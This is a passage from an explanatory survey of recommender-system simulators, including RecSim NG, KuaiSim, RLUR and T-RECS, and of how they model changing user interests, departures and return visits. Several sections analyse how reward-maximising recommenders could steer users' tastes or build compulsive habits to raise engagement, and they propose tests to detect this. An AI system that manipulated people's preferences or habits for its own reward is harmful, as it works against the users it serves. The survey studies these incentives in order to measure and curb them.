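RecSim simulates one user at a time, and the researcher has to set the parameters of that user's behaviour. In 2019, Ie and colleagues planned to fit user models to logs and run them on faster hardware. RecSim NG, Google's 2021 redesign, does both. It also simulates many users and content providers at once. One of its three sample environments gives a recommender an incentive to change users' interests. Interests stay fixed in the other two, as do musical tastes in a later study of YouTube Music.

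### One network for many agents

*RecSim NG* (2021), the white paper that describes the platform, treats a simulation as a dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of random quantities joined by arrows, and an arrow from one quantity to another means that the second depends directly on the first. In a dynamic network, the same pattern repeats at every step, and some arrows run from one step to the next. If xᵢ,ₜ is quantity i at step t, the probability of a whole simulated history is

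p(x₀) × ∏ₜ ∏ᵢ p(xᵢ,ₜ | parents of xᵢ,ₜ),

where the parents are the quantities with arrows into xᵢ,ₜ. RecSim's formula has the same form for one user and one recommender. In RecSim NG, the quantities can belong to any number of users, recommenders, content providers and advertisers.

*Demonstrating Principled Uncertainty Modeling for Recommender Ecosystems with RecSim NG* (Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) describes three kinds of building block that let researchers specify the network without drawing thousands of arrows by hand. Entities are the participants, such as users and recommenders. Behaviours are what they do, such as choosing an item or updating their state. A story specifies who interacts with whom and in what order. For example, providers offer items, the recommender picks a slate for each user, the users choose, and everyone's state changes. The program then turns the story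 into a network.

A researcher can model each part of the user state as static or dynamic. A static model draws a value at the start and keeps it, while a dynamic model updates the value at every step. The researcher decides whether that update depends on what the user consumed.

The network makes it fairly easy to see whether manipulation is possible, because a recommender can change a user's interests only if a path of arrows leads from the slate to those interests. A researcher can look for such a path before running the simulation, and can remove one arrow to get a control population that is otherwise the same.

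### How an interest moves

The white paper gives this rule for a user's interest vector S after she consumes an item:

Sₜ₊₁ = Sₜ + η·q·(F − Sₜ) + noise.

F is the item's feature vector, q is its quality, and η is the user's sensitivity, which controls how easily her interests move. The difference F − Sₜ points from her current interests towards the item, so a good item moves her interests towards it.

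Suppose η is 0.1 and q is 0.8. Each item then closes 8% of the gap between the user's interests and the item's features. After ten similar items, 0.92¹⁰, or about 43%, of the original gap remains. Without noise, a user whose interest in a topic starts at 0 would have an interest of about 0.57 after ten items with a value of 1 for that topic.

An item of quality 0 has no effect, and an item of negative quality pushes the user away. At a quality of −0.5, each item widens the gap by 5%, and ten items widen it by about 63%.

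In RecSim's SlateQ environment, the direction in which a user's interest in a topic shifted depended on whether she already liked it, so a recommender could strengthen a taste more easily than it could create one. Under the new rule, the direction depends on the item's quality. A recommender can give a user an interest she never had if she consumes the items. If she only chooses items close to her current interests, the recommender would have to shift those interests in small steps.

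The noise term adds exogenous drift, so a researcher still needs a baseline recommender.

### Nudging users towards better topics

In the first sample environment, topics differ in quality and users' interests can change. The white paper describes training a recommender with REINFORCE on 1,000 simulated users for 100 steps each, with slates of two items. REINFORCE makes a choice more likely in future if high rewards followed it. Those rewards can come many steps later, so the algorithm can learn to accept a smaller reward now if the recommendation changes the user in a way that raises later rewards.

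The designers expect the policy to do so, writing that it is inclined to "gradually nudge the user's interests" towards better topics. With the illustrative sensitivity and quality used above, a user who consumed 50 good items on one topic during her 100 steps would close 98% of the gap, so there is enough time for a large shift to be worthwhile.

The environment therefore contains a manipulation incentive in the sense used here, although the designers present the nudge as good for users. As in the SlateQ environment, you could not tell from a rising reward how much of the gain came from nudging.

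### Users who stop choosing

In the second environment, interests are fixed and satisfaction changes. When satisfaction falls far enough, users stop choosing anything from their slates.

A multinomial logit model shows how this can work. Suppose a slate has two items, each with a utility of 1, and choosing nothing has a utility of 0. The user chooses nothing about 16% of the time. If a fall in satisfaction lowers the utility of both items by 3, she chooses nothing about 79% of the time, although she still likes the two items equally. In effect she has left, but this kind of dropout has no return time, so it is a poor substitute for a measure of retention.

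A long-horizon policy can gain by keeping such users satisfied, as in the chocolate-and-kale model, but not by changing their tastes. A researcher who saw only the responses could easily mistake dissatisfaction for a change of taste, because dissatisfied users and users who have lost interest in the topic both ignore the slate.

### Running a simulation in reverse

Researchers can use RecSim NG to estimate which of these explanations is more likely. Because the network assigns a probability to every step, the program can calculate the probability of an entire history, also called a trajectory. The tutorial *RecSim NG Dealing With Uncertainty* does this with a module named log_probability. A researcher can then use maximum likelihood estimation, adjusting parameters such as sensitivity until the model makes real histories as probable as possible. The program can also calculate how a small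 change in each parameter would alter this probability, and the fitting procedure uses that to adjust the parameter in the right direction.

The same calculation can estimate hidden quantities. Mladenov and Hsu describe running a model "in reverse" to infer users' most likely preferences, intentions and satisfaction from their recorded clicks and ratings. They suggest using these estimates to judge the quality of users' experience.

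The earlier user with two topics shows what such estimates can and can't establish. Suppose a recommender shows her topic B ten times, and she clicks once in the first five showings and four times in the last five. Three models might explain this:

| Model | Probability of this exact sequence |
|---|---|
| Click rate for B stays at 0.3 | 0.0004 |
| Rate jumps to 0.8 because she has seen B five times | 0.0059 |
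| Rate jumps to 0.8 after five steps, whatever she sees | 0.0059 |

The record is about 14 times as likely if the user's taste changed as it is if taste stayed fixed. A fixed rate of 0.5 fits better than 0.3, but the record's probability under it is still only 0.001. The record cannot distinguish the second model from the third, because the recommender showed B at every step. Even a million users with the same history would not help. Distinguishing the models requires other users who saw something else for five steps and then saw B, and whom the recommender did not choose for their interest in B.

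The fitted value of a parameter such as sensitivity also depends on the rule for updating interests, which the researcher chose.

### Fitted users on YouTube Music

Hsu, Mladenov and colleagues used RecSim NG to fit simulated users to real logs, then checked the predictions against a live service (*Minimizing Live Experiments in Recommender Systems*, 2024). Theirs appears to be the latest published study to run on the platform. Any from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, although *UserArena* still cites the platform in 2026. An index copy of the code's home page, Google Research's *RecSim NG* (2021), lists the last change as April 2022.

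The study concerns new users of YouTube Music, who scroll through a list of artists and select the ones they like. The recommender chooses which artists to show next based on the selections so far. Users go through this process once, before the service knows much about them.

Hsu and colleagues fitted two models by maximum likelihood. The first generates a user's location, device and favourite artists. The researchers identified real users' favourites as the artists they listened to most in their first weeks on the service. The second model uses these favourites to predict whether the user will select or skip each artist, and whether the user will continue. It is a recurrent neural network, which updates a set of internal numbers after every response. These numbers can reflect growing frustration or engagement, but none is labelled as such.

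The researchers fitted both models to logs from an old policy and used them to predict the effect of a new one, which favoured artists that users seemed likely to select. They also ran a live experiment. After the new policy launched, they could compare both predictions with what happened in one large group of users:

| | Users | Change in artists selected | Change in artists shown |
|---|---|---|---|
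| Simulation | 200,000 | +1.36% (−0.11 to 2.83) | −1.02% (−1.74 to −0.31) |
| Live experiment | about 134,000 | −0.76% (−5.05 to 3.04) | −1.25% (−3.57 to 1.07) |
| After launch | 500,000 | +1.17% (−0.03 to 2.36) | −0.78% (−1.15 to −0.41) |

The simulation came closer than the live experiment on both measures. This is unusually direct evidence that simulated users can predict a real change in behaviour, although the live experiment's ranges are wide enough to include the same results. The simulation's narrower ranges also slightly overstate its reliability, because adding simulated users reduces the effect of chance without correcting errors in the model.

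A second test was less conclusive. Hsu and colleagues compared three versions of another policy in simulation and in a large live test, and both tests ranked the versions in the same order. When they divided the live data into three smaller experiments, each gave a different ranking. But the versions differed by less than one percentage point in the large test, with margins of error of one to two points, and a random ranking would be right one time in six.

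The main limitation for studying manipulation is that users' favourite artists never change. Artists shown during a session can affect whether the user goes on selecting, but not what she likes. The way the researchers measured tastes could also hide real changes. Suppose a new user selects one jazz artist, the service plays her jazz for weeks, and she comes to love it. The researchers would then record jazz as her taste from the start. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that early recommendations affect later listening, but expect the effect to shrink as users search and explore for themselves. Treating tastes as fixed may be a reasonable approximation for choosing a sign-up screen, but it leaves out most of what a study of induced preference shift would measure.

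They also say that predictions for a new policy require varied training data, and that the policy can't be radically different from the logged ones. A policy that steered users towards unfamiliar music for weeks would probably be too different.

### When providers respond too

The third environment adds content providers. Mladenov and Hsu describe a version in which each user has a fixed interest vector that the recommender can see. A user's utility from an item is how well it matches her interests, plus noise. A provider's utility is the number of its items that users have recently chosen, and providers with higher utility supply more items.

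The myopic policy always recommends the items that match best. Providers who are popular at first produce more, which gives them more chances to be chosen, while the others dwindle. The alternative policy promotes providers who have had little attention. In the white paper's experiment, user utility was 161.34 under this policy and 130.77 under the myopic one, a gain of about 23%.

A small example shows how such a gain can arise. Suppose there are 90 mainstream users, 10 niche users, and one provider for each group. Each user gets 2 points of utility from an item by her own group's provider. From the other provider's items, a mainstream user gets 1.5 points and a niche user only 0.5. A provider quits if fewer than 15 users choose its items in a round.

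A myopic policy earns 200 points in the first round, but the niche provider then quits and the total falls to 185 a round. If the recommender instead sends five mainstream users to the niche provider each round, the total stays at 197.5 a round, and the cumulative total is higher after two rounds. Those five users get something slightly worse than they could have had.

An earlier version by Mladenov and colleagues hides users' interests from the recommender and adds a satisfaction score based on what they have consumed. Each user belongs to a provider's community and has interests close to that provider's. (The 2020 description makes a community more popular the further it is from the centre, but also calls the centre mainstream, so the relationship is presumably reversed.) Again the myopic policy drives niche providers out, and their users get mainstream content that suits them less well.

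All of this changes what users consume but not what they like, so it is another possible explanation for a shift in clicks, besides the four described at the start. If niche users turn to mainstream items because nothing else is left, their records will look as though their tastes had changed.

Adding the first environment's interest rule to this one could create an incentive to manipulate users that neither the white paper nor the 2020 demonstration examines. In the example above, if the recommender could turn the ten niche users into mainstream ones, it would earn 200 points a round without keeping the niche provider in business, compared with 197.5 for serving everyone's existing tastes. Over a long enough horizon, even a recommender rewarded for user utility could earn more reward by making users more alike than by supporting a varied catalogue.

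Some evidence from a real service suggests that promoting providers need not drive users away. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025) describes a system on Kwai, a short-video platform with over 100 million users, designed to get creators' new videos more exposure and feedback. To measure its effect on creators, the researchers split both creators and users into groups, so that users saw only creators in their own group. The number of daily users and the time they spent watching did not fall, but this isn't evidence for the gain in user utility that RecSim NG predicts.

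Some more recent research on providers doesn't use RecSim NG. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025), a study of competition among creators, uses its own simulation, built from film and video ratings. It takes 943 users from one dataset and 5,130 from another, and represents their tastes by vectors estimated from the ratings. Ten randomly chosen items serve as the creators' starting strategies. The creators can adapt to the recommender, but the users' tastes stay fixed at their estimated values, which the simulation treats as true.

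### Turning the first environment into a test

A few changes could turn the first environment into a test of manipulation. The proposal below uses illustrative numbers. The white paper suggests varying how interests evolve and how far ahead the recommender plans, which would be the natural starting point.

The most important change is to reward the recommender more for a lower-quality topic, so that its reward conflicts with what helps users, unlike in the SlateQ environment. That topic's quality must still be above zero. If it were negative, every item on the topic would push users away from it, and the test would find no steering only because the rule made steering impossible.

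Suppose topic A has a quality of 0.8 and pays 1 point, while topic B has a quality of 0.4 and pays 2 points. The recommender shows one item per step. To keep the arithmetic simple, the user consumes every item, and the reward is the topic's payment multiplied by her current interest in it. She starts with an interest of 1 in A and 0 in B. Without noise, two simple policies earn the following:

| Steps | Always A | Always B, sensitivity 0 | Always B, sensitivity 0.05 | Always B, sensitivity 0.1 |
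|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 6.8 | 12.1 |
| 41 | 41 | 0 | 25.7 | 41.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 113.3 | 150.8 |

With a sensitivity of 0.1, always showing B becomes the better policy at 41 steps. With a sensitivity of 0.05, it does so at 81 steps, and with a sensitivity of zero, it never does. A recommender that steers users because steering increases its total reward should therefore do so only when users are sensitive enough and the horizon is long enough. If it showed the same preference for B when sensitivity was zero, there would have to be another cause, such as a failure to learn.

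Scoring the outcome by the user's initial interests would reveal the loss to her. After 100 steps, the B policy has earned 50% more than the A policy, but by her original tastes, everything she consumed under B is worth nothing, compared with 100 under A. By her final tastes, what she consumed under B is worth 98. Carroll and colleagues instead compare users' preferences with those they would have developed under a recommender considered safe.

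The rule for changing interests should vary too, because psychologists have found several ways preferences form. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022) models three of them. In one, mere exposure, people come to like something because they have encountered it. A simple version would drop quality from RecSim NG's rule, so each item would close a tenth of the gap at a sensitivity of 0.1. Showing B would then become worthwhile after 17 steps instead of 41.

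Operant conditioning, in which people's preferences move towards things that turned out better than expected, could have the opposite effect. If the user expects a quality of 0.6, topic B disappoints her every time, and her interest moves away from it. The third finding, hedonic adaptation, is that satisfaction returns to its usual level after a while. This would matter most in the second environment, where it would limit how long a recommender could benefit from pleasing someone. So the same recommender could have a strong incentive to steer its users, a weak one or none, depending on which finding describes them best.

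In a full experiment, users would choose from slates and the recommender would have to learn. With two items per slate, users could refuse B while their interest in it was still low, so steering them would take more steps. The comparison suggested for the SlateQ environment would also work here, with a second recommender trained on users whose sensitivity is zero.

A failure to steer would be harder to interpret, because REINFORCE may not discover a reward that takes more than 40 steps to appear. The researcher could run the always-B policy directly and check whether it earned more before concluding that the incentive was absent. The researcher could also examine all 1,000 interest vectors separately, since a recommender that moved half its users towards B and the other half away could leave the average interest unchanged.

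## KuaiSim: leaving a session and returning days later

KuaiSim simulates users who leave and return after a number of days that depends partly on what the recommender showed them. In the simulators described so far, users who leave never come back, except in SARDINE, where the absence always lasts five steps. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built KuaiSim from the logs of the video app Kuaishou so that researchers could train recommenders to bring users back sooner. People tend to abandon a service that disappoints them, which makes retention look like a healthier goal than clicks. However, people also return out of habit, and KuaiSim has no variable that researchers could use to distinguish habit from satisfaction.

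### Seven kinds of response

Virtual Taobao generates its customers, but KuaiSim starts from real ones. It draws a profile and a recent history from KuaiRand-Pure, a dataset of about 1.4 million interactions between 27,077 Kuaishou users and 7,551 videos. When the recommender shows a slate, the simulator works out the user's response in four steps:

1. A Transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, turns the user's history and profile into a list of numbers.
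2. The program joins this list to the profile to form the user state, s.
3. A second network turns s into weights. Multiplying these by a video's features gives the likelihood of each response, less a penalty if the video resembles others on the slate.
4. The program draws the responses at random from these likelihoods.

The seven possible responses are a click, a long view, a like, a comment, a follow, a forward and a "hate". Each of the first six adds one point to the reward, and a hate subtracts one. A high reward therefore doesn't necessarily mean the user was pleased. A video that a user clicks, watches at length and then hates still earns one point. In the logs, users had clicked on 45% of the videos they marked as hated and had watched 25% of them at length.

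Zhao and colleagues trained the response model to predict the logged responses. Kuaishou had replaced some recommended videos with random ones. Like Taobao's random search policy, the random videos help separate users' tastes from the old recommender's choices, but they reveal little about the effect of watching one topic for weeks.

After each step, the simulator adds the slate and the responses to the user's history, which the Transformer takes as input at the next step. In this design, a recommendation can have a lasting effect on the user's responses only through that history.

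### When patience runs out

Each user starts a session with a stock of patience, which the paper calls "temper", and leaves when it falls to a threshold. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of how patience falls. According to the text, unsatisfactory recommendations use it up faster. The printed algorithm subtracts the reward from patience, so good recommendations would drive users away. With a starting patience of 20 and a threshold of 1, a session would end after 19 steps if each slate earned 1 point, after 38 if each earned half a point, and never if they earned nothing. Unless a session reached its maximum length first, every recommender that earned anything would collect about 19 points in total.

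The published results agree with the text. Zhao and colleagues trained five reinforcement learning algorithms to maximise reward over a session:

| Algorithm | Average reward per step | Steps before the user left |
|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.595 | 14.02 |
| SA2C | 0.625 | 14.34 |
| TD3 | 0.648 | 14.63 |
| DDPG | 0.684 | 14.89 |
| HAC | 0.690 | 14.98 |

Users stayed longer when the reward was higher. The figures closely fit a rule in which patience starts at about 20 and falls at each step by 2 minus the reward. Multiplying the number of steps by (2 minus the average reward) gives between 19.6 and 19.8 for all five algorithms, and the paper's other results for whole sessions come within about 1% of the same total. The code therefore probably reduces patience more after bad recommendations, and the printed line is a mistake or a simplification.

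*Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets* (Si and Wei, 2026), however, reports modifying the leave module "to make session length depend on the responses", which suggests that the version it started from did not do this well enough. In the modified version, patience falls by a small amount if the user responds positively to any item on the slate, and by 2 otherwise. When the small amount was 0.4, several recommenders reached a ceiling of 48 steps, as expected with a starting patience of 20. KuaiSim users should print the patience variable for a few good and bad slates before interpreting session lengths.

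Under either of the plausible rules, patience gives a long-horizon policy the same reason to prolong sessions as the time budget in RecSim.

### When the user comes back

When a user leaves, KuaiSim calculates p, the probability that she returns the next day:

p = bᵤ + 0.5r + 0.75b.

Here bᵤ is a personal term that a neural network computes from the user state, r is the reward, and b is the same for everyone. Zhao and colleagues adjusted b to match the return times in the logs. The probability that she returns on day d is then

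(1 − p)^(d−1) × p,

which is called a geometric distribution. If p is 0.6, she returns after one day with a probability of 60%, after two days with a probability of 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, and after three days with a probability of 9.6%. Her average absence is 1/p, or about 1.7 days. If p is 0.3, the average rises to about 3.3 days.

KuaiSim caps absences at ten days because almost nobody in the logs stayed away longer. As a result, no simulated user abandons the service. After a set number of sessions, the program replaces each user with another, regardless of how the recommender treated them. The logs also combine each day's activity into one session, so the simulator cannot represent someone opening the app six times in an afternoon, one of the more obvious signs of compulsive use.

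According to the paper's text, better recommendations make users more likely to return, but in the printed algorithm, r is the reward from the last step alone. If the code does the same, earlier slates can affect p only by changing the history that determines bᵤ, and a recommender can improve retention by saving its best slate for the end. Suppose the other two terms add up to 0.3. A session that was good until the last step, but ended with a reward of 0.2, would give a p of 0.4 and an average absence of 2.5 days. A dull session that ended with a reward of 0.8 would give a p of 0.7 and an average absence of 1.4 days.

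The code's documentation, *Online simulator for RL-based recommendation*, describes retention data that pair an encoding of each session with the number of days before the user returned. This is consistent with a personal term that depends on the whole session, but it doesn't establish which reward the program adds. Printing the three terms of p for a few sessions would show which reward it adds and how it keeps p below 1. A final reward of 2 would add 1 to the probability, and the published algorithm has no step to limit it.

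### RLUR: rewarding short absences

Reinforcement Learning for User Retention (RLUR), the method that did best on KuaiSim's retention task, came from Kuaishou. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, designed it to work on top of the app's existing models, which predict eight kinds of response to each video. RLUR's policy chooses how much weight to give each prediction, and the app shows the six videos with the highest weighted totals. The objective is to minimise

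T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …,

where Tᵢ is the user's return time after session i. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95 and apply it only between sessions. If they discounted by the same factor at each request within a session, then over 20 requests the effect of the return time would shrink by almost two-thirds.

Learning is difficult when the reward arrives hours or days after the recommendations, so RLUR uses several techniques to help. It also rewards watch time and interactions, and gives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar user states. It divides each return time by a prediction of that return time, so the policy gets less credit for users who would have come back quickly anyway. It trains separate policies for very active and less active users, because the very active ones would otherwise dominate training. It also limits the influence of training data that came from a very different policy.

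Cai and colleagues compared RLUR with two alternatives in a simulator with the same three modules as KuaiSim, and Zhao and colleagues later repeated the comparison in KuaiSim. One alternative was the cross-entropy method (CEM), which tries many sets of weights, keeps the best and draws the next batch near them. The other was TD3, a general reinforcement learning algorithm.

| | Return time, earlier simulator | Retention, earlier simulator | Return time, KuaiSim | Retention, KuaiSim |
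|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | 2.036 days | 0.587 | 3.573 days | 0.572 |
| TD3 | 2.009 days | 0.592 | 3.556 days | 0.581 |
| RLUR | 1.892 days | 0.618 | 3.481 days | 0.607 |

The return times are averages over all sessions. Cai and colleagues define retention as the share of users who return the next day. Zhao and colleagues define it only as "the average ratio of visiting the system again". In KuaiSim, RLUR shortened the average absence by about two hours compared with CEM and raised retention by 3.5 percentage points.

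The KuaiSim figures are hard to reconcile if both papers mean next-day return. If every user had a 60.7% chance of returning each day, the average absence would be about 1.65 days. For the average to be 3.481 days, the 39.3% who did not return the next day would have to stay away for an average of 7.3 days, not far below the ten-day cap. The paper also mentions return times of 2.2 to 2.3 days when discussing session length, but its graph shows 3.55 to 3.85. The three methods rank in the same order in both simulators, and that ranking is more trustworthy than the values.

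The live gains were far smaller than the simulated ones. Cai and colleagues compared RLUR with CEM on Kuaishou for more than 100 days. People opened the app 0.45% more often under RLUR, and next-day retention rose by 0.053%, compared with 5.3% in their simulator. A gain of 0.053% still matters to a company with Kuaishou's audience, but the simulator is little help in estimating how much a recommender can change real people's return visits.

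Part of the reason is that people often come back for reasons unrelated to their last session. *AURO* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that the chance of a user returning the next day to a popular short-video app was about 70% in one week and 81% in another. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues, 2025), a study of Pinterest, lists notifications and changes in what the user is looking for among the other possible causes. Someone comparing return rates before and after a change to the recommender could therefore attribute to it a swing two hundred times as large as RLUR's live gain.

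Another of RLUR's simulated results bears on manipulation. In a simplified version of the method, a policy optimized only for the next return (γ = 0) had an average return time of 2.001 days. Optimizing for later returns as well (γ = 0.9) reduced this to 1.961 days. Such an improvement would be expected if recommendations in one session changed how soon users came back after later sessions. Cai and colleagues did not look for such a change, and a 2% gap could have other causes, such as easier learning.

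### Higher scores and realism

Zhao and colleagues also rebuilt four earlier simulators on the KuaiRand data and compared them with KuaiSim. For each, they measured how well it predicted clicks and how much reward a DDPG recommender earned per session:

| Simulator | Click AUC | Total reward per session |
|---|---|---|
| RecoGym | 0.6729 | 7.194 |
| RecSim | 0.6842 | 9.347 |
| VirtualTaobao | 0.6866 | 9.570 |
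| RL4RS | 0.6929 | 9.235 |
| KuaiSim | 0.7234 | 10.081 |

AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen clicked video a higher score than a randomly chosen unclicked one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1, so KuaiSim was moderately good at predicting clicks and somewhat better than the others.

The reward column is not evidence of realism, although Zhao and colleagues treat it as evidence. If each recommender earned its reward in the simulator that trained it, the column measures how easy it is to earn rewards from the simulated users, and a simulator whose users clicked on everything would rank first. If all five recommenders earned their rewards in KuaiSim, the one trained there had an advantage because it was tested in the same simulator. A better test would run one fixed policy in each simulator and compare its rewards with those the same policy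 earned from real users.

Even the AUC result is less reassuring than it looks, because a model can achieve a respectable AUC by learning which videos are popular with everybody. Si and Wei found that the simulator's click responses varied little from one user to another, while likes depended more on the user's preferences. They noticed this while preparing other experiments and did not carry out a full audit. But if it holds in general, a recommender rewarded for clicks in KuaiSim would gain almost nothing from changing a user's tastes, because users with different tastes click on much the same things. Likes would be a better reward for testing whether a recommender steers users, although users liked fewer than 1% of the videos in the sample that Xue and colleagues describe.

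AUC also measures only how well the simulator predicts single responses to logged situations. It does not measure whether simulated users leave and return when real users would, or whether the simulator can predict how a year of a new policy would affect users.

### Other rules for leaving and returning

Researchers have modelled departure and return in several other ways, and each gives a recommender something different to exploit.

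In the KuaiRand environment of EasyRL4Rec, a software library for recommendation research, users leave when recommendations become repetitive. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) describes a version in which departure depends on repeated tags among recently shown videos, and episodes last at most 30 recommendations. A recommender can prolong these sessions through variety alone, whether or not the user enjoys the videos. One clear advantage over KuaiSim is that this environment uses different user models to generate responses for training and evaluation. A policy that had learned to exploit errors in the first model would probably lose that benefit under the second.

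Xue and colleagues modified KuaiSim so that the probabilities of leaving and returning change from one episode to the next, whatever the recommender does. This exogenous drift makes the simulator more like the app they studied. Their return module also predicts a separate probability for each day, so it could represent someone who visits every Saturday, whereas KuaiSim's geometric rule gives a user the same chance of returning on every day of her absence. In the modified simulator, 76.5% of users returned the next day under RLUR and 82.4% under the new method, AURO. In a live test, AURO raised seven-day retention by about 0.014% over RLUR, again a much smaller gain than in simulation, though the measures differ.

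Accordion, a trainable simulator that James McInerney and colleagues presented in 2021, treats visits as a Poisson process, the standard model for events that can happen at any moment at a given rate. If a user's rate is half a visit per day, her average wait is two days and the chance that she visits within the first day is 39%. McInerney and colleagues designed the simulator to capture how a user's history and the quality of her slates affect when she visits. In a model like this, a recommender can benefit from anything that raises the visit rate. The rate is useful to record, but it doesn't show whether a user visits often out of pleasure or compulsion.

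### A change of taste or a better guess

The nearest thing KuaiSim has to a stored interest vector is the set of weights that the second network computes from the user state. These weights change as the user's history grows. According to the code's documentation, the program treats its state encoder as the true transition model for the user. In that sense, recommendations can change a KuaiSim user's preferences.

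But the encoder learned from logs, where a user's history is mainly evidence of tastes she already had. Suppose half of all users click on 80% of cooking videos, the other half click on 20%, and their tastes never change. For a new user with no history, a model should predict a 50% chance of a click. If she clicks on one cooking video, the prediction for the next should rise to 68%, and if she ignores it, the prediction should fall to 32%. A real user's tastes are the same after the click as before, but KuaiSim uses the prediction to determine how the simulated user behaves, so her click probability rises from 50% to 68%.

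A researcher could test whether the model has learned anything more than this. In the example, half of the users click on the first cooking video, so the average probability afterwards is still 50%. If a model has only learned to infer fixed tastes, and does so accurately, showing a topic will raise some users' probabilities and lower others', but it won't move the average. The researcher could therefore calculate each user's chance of liking a fixed set of test videos before and after a month of recommendations, without adding the test to the user's history. If the average rose under a long-horizon policy but not under random slates, the policy would have changed the simulated users.

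As with any simulator learned from logs, the policy might still have achieved this by exploiting an error in the model.

The personal return term has the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues include it because very active users come back sooner than others. A network trained on this pattern might give a higher return probability to anyone whose history resembles that of a very active user. The recommender could then improve its score by making histories look that way, even if real users with such histories come back often for unrelated reasons. Jiang and colleagues similarly found that Pinterest users who soon went back to something they had saved were more active over the following month, but they warn that this may only be because active people go back sooner.

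### Satisfaction, habit and the next visit

Rewarding retention is meant to correct for the faults of rewarding clicks. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Retention through Generative Flow Networks*, give the example of addictive content that gets many clicks at first but soon loses its appeal. A recommender that maximises clicks would keep showing it, while one rewarded for return visits would learn to stop. They therefore treat the return signal as an estimate of the user's satisfaction at the end of a session. Their method multiplies a reward for frequent return by an exponential function of the immediate rewards, and spreads the credit for the result over the recommendations that led to it.

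This works if the appeal of addictive content fades before the user's next visit, but not if the content builds a habit of opening the app. A person may return every evening because she enjoyed the last session, or because she opens the app without thinking whenever she sits down, even if she wishes she didn't. The recommender gets the same reward in both cases. If habits are easier to create than good recommendations, training a policy to shorten absences favors creating habits, even if nobody intends it.

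RLUR weakens that incentive by dividing the return time by its predicted value, which reduces the credit for users who would have come back anyway. If the prediction uses a user's recent visits, it would eventually reflect a habit that the recommender had created. The policy would still gain while the habit was forming, because the user would come back sooner than predicted.

In KuaiSim, the reward and personal terms of p do not reliably separate satisfaction from habit, because the personal term comes from the whole history and could equally reflect lasting satisfaction with earlier sessions. A researcher could track both terms and check whether a policy raised the personal term above its level for the same users under random slates. An increase would show that the policy had made return less dependent on the reward, but not that it had made return habitual.

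Returning even when the content is poor is a stronger sign of habit. KuaiSim's formula cannot represent this because it gives the reward the same weight, 0.5, for every user. Lowering the final reward by 0.6 therefore lowers any user's return probability by 0.3. The user's history may then change the personal term too, but the formula has no way to make a user less sensitive to quality.

One recent environment does separate the two. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, model a user as a reinforcement learner with two systems. One plans ahead and the other repeats whatever has paid off in the past. The user values an action at

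β × (planned value) + (1 − β) × (habitual value).

Suppose scrolling has a planned value of −1, because the user foresees a bad night's sleep, and a habitual value of 2. Doing something else is worth 0. If β, the weight on the planned value, is 0.8, scrolling is worth −0.4 and she puts the phone down. If β is 0.5, scrolling is worth 0.5 and she scrolls, against her own plan. The simulator stores both values, so a researcher can see whether a recommender has raised the habitual one.

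Short use of the simulated platform has a 50% chance of turning into long use, which can have harmful after-effects. Livella and colleagues gave their recommender two modules. One earns a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when she rejects it. The other earns a point when she avoids content and loses one for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user and compared this design with a recommender whose modules both maximised engagement.

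Under the engagement-maximising recommender, most users for whom the majority of content was addictive ended up choosing short-term rewards too often, which Livella and colleagues classify as addicted behaviour. Adding the second module reduced this, but many users eventually gave up the platform. Updating both modules after every interaction worked better, and more users alternated between the platform and healthy activities. These results depend heavily on the simulator's rules, because the designers decided in advance which states were healthy and what long use would lead to. The environment can show that a recommender exploits habit in simulated users built this way, but it was not fitted to logs and does not estimate how common such users are.

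KuaiSim could borrow the idea. The program would store a habit strength h between 0 and 1 for each user, which would rise with each visit and fade during absences. The return probability could then be

(1 − h)(0.3 + 0.5r) + 0.9h.

A user with no habit would have a 60% chance of returning the next day after a final reward of 0.6, and a 30% chance after a reward of zero. At a habit strength h of 0.8, the chances would be 84% and 78%. A recommender that had built the habit could therefore serve poor sessions with very little effect on next-day returns, and a researcher could see from the stored value of h that habit was the reason.

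KuaiSim's training logs would not be enough to set these numbers, because they record when people returned but not whether they were glad to. Data on return visits with a clear purpose might help. In their work on Pinterest, Jiang and colleagues treat tapping on a saved item as more deliberate than scrolling past it. When they trained the recommender to favour items people were likely to save and revisit, the number of active users rose by 0.1% in a test on 24 million people. Going back to a saved recipe is better evidence of satisfaction than opening an app, though people can form habits around that too. Asking users whether they had meant to spend the evening on the app would be more direct.

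## T-RECS and other toolkits for studying effects on whole populations

Researchers built KuaiSim and most of the simulators before it to train better recommenders. They built T-RECS to study what ordinary recommenders do to a population of users over time. Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) introduced it after surveying 15 earlier simulation studies of filter bubbles, popularity bias, misinformation and similar problems. Twelve of the 15 each used software written for that study alone, and the measures varied so much that the results were hard to compare.

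T-RECS stores each user's true tastes separately from the recommender's estimate of them, and it can let those tastes shift toward what the user consumes. A simulation can therefore show that a recommender has changed users' tastes. But T-RECS has no reward for the recommender to maximise, so it can't show that the recommender benefits from changing them.

### One step in T-RECS

T-RECS's *Source code for models.recommender* runs the following loop for all users at once:

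1. Content creators, if the simulation has any, add new items.
2. The recommender predicts how much each user would like each item and shows her the items with the highest predictions, possibly with some random ones mixed in.
3. Each user chooses one item.
4. The recommender records the choices.
5. Creators adjust what they make, and users' tastes move if the researcher has switched this on.
6. The recommender updates its predictions, and the program records the measurements.

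By default, a user's score for an item is the dot product of her profile (her interest vector) and the item's attributes, and she picks the item with the highest score on her slate. An optional setting multiplies each score by the item's position raised to a power, so that items near the top get more attention. With a power of −0.5, an item in third place keeps 58% of its score. If a user dislikes everything on her slate, however, the setting favors items lower down, because shrinking a negative score raises it. For example, an item in third place with a score of −1 beats one in first place with a score of −0.6.

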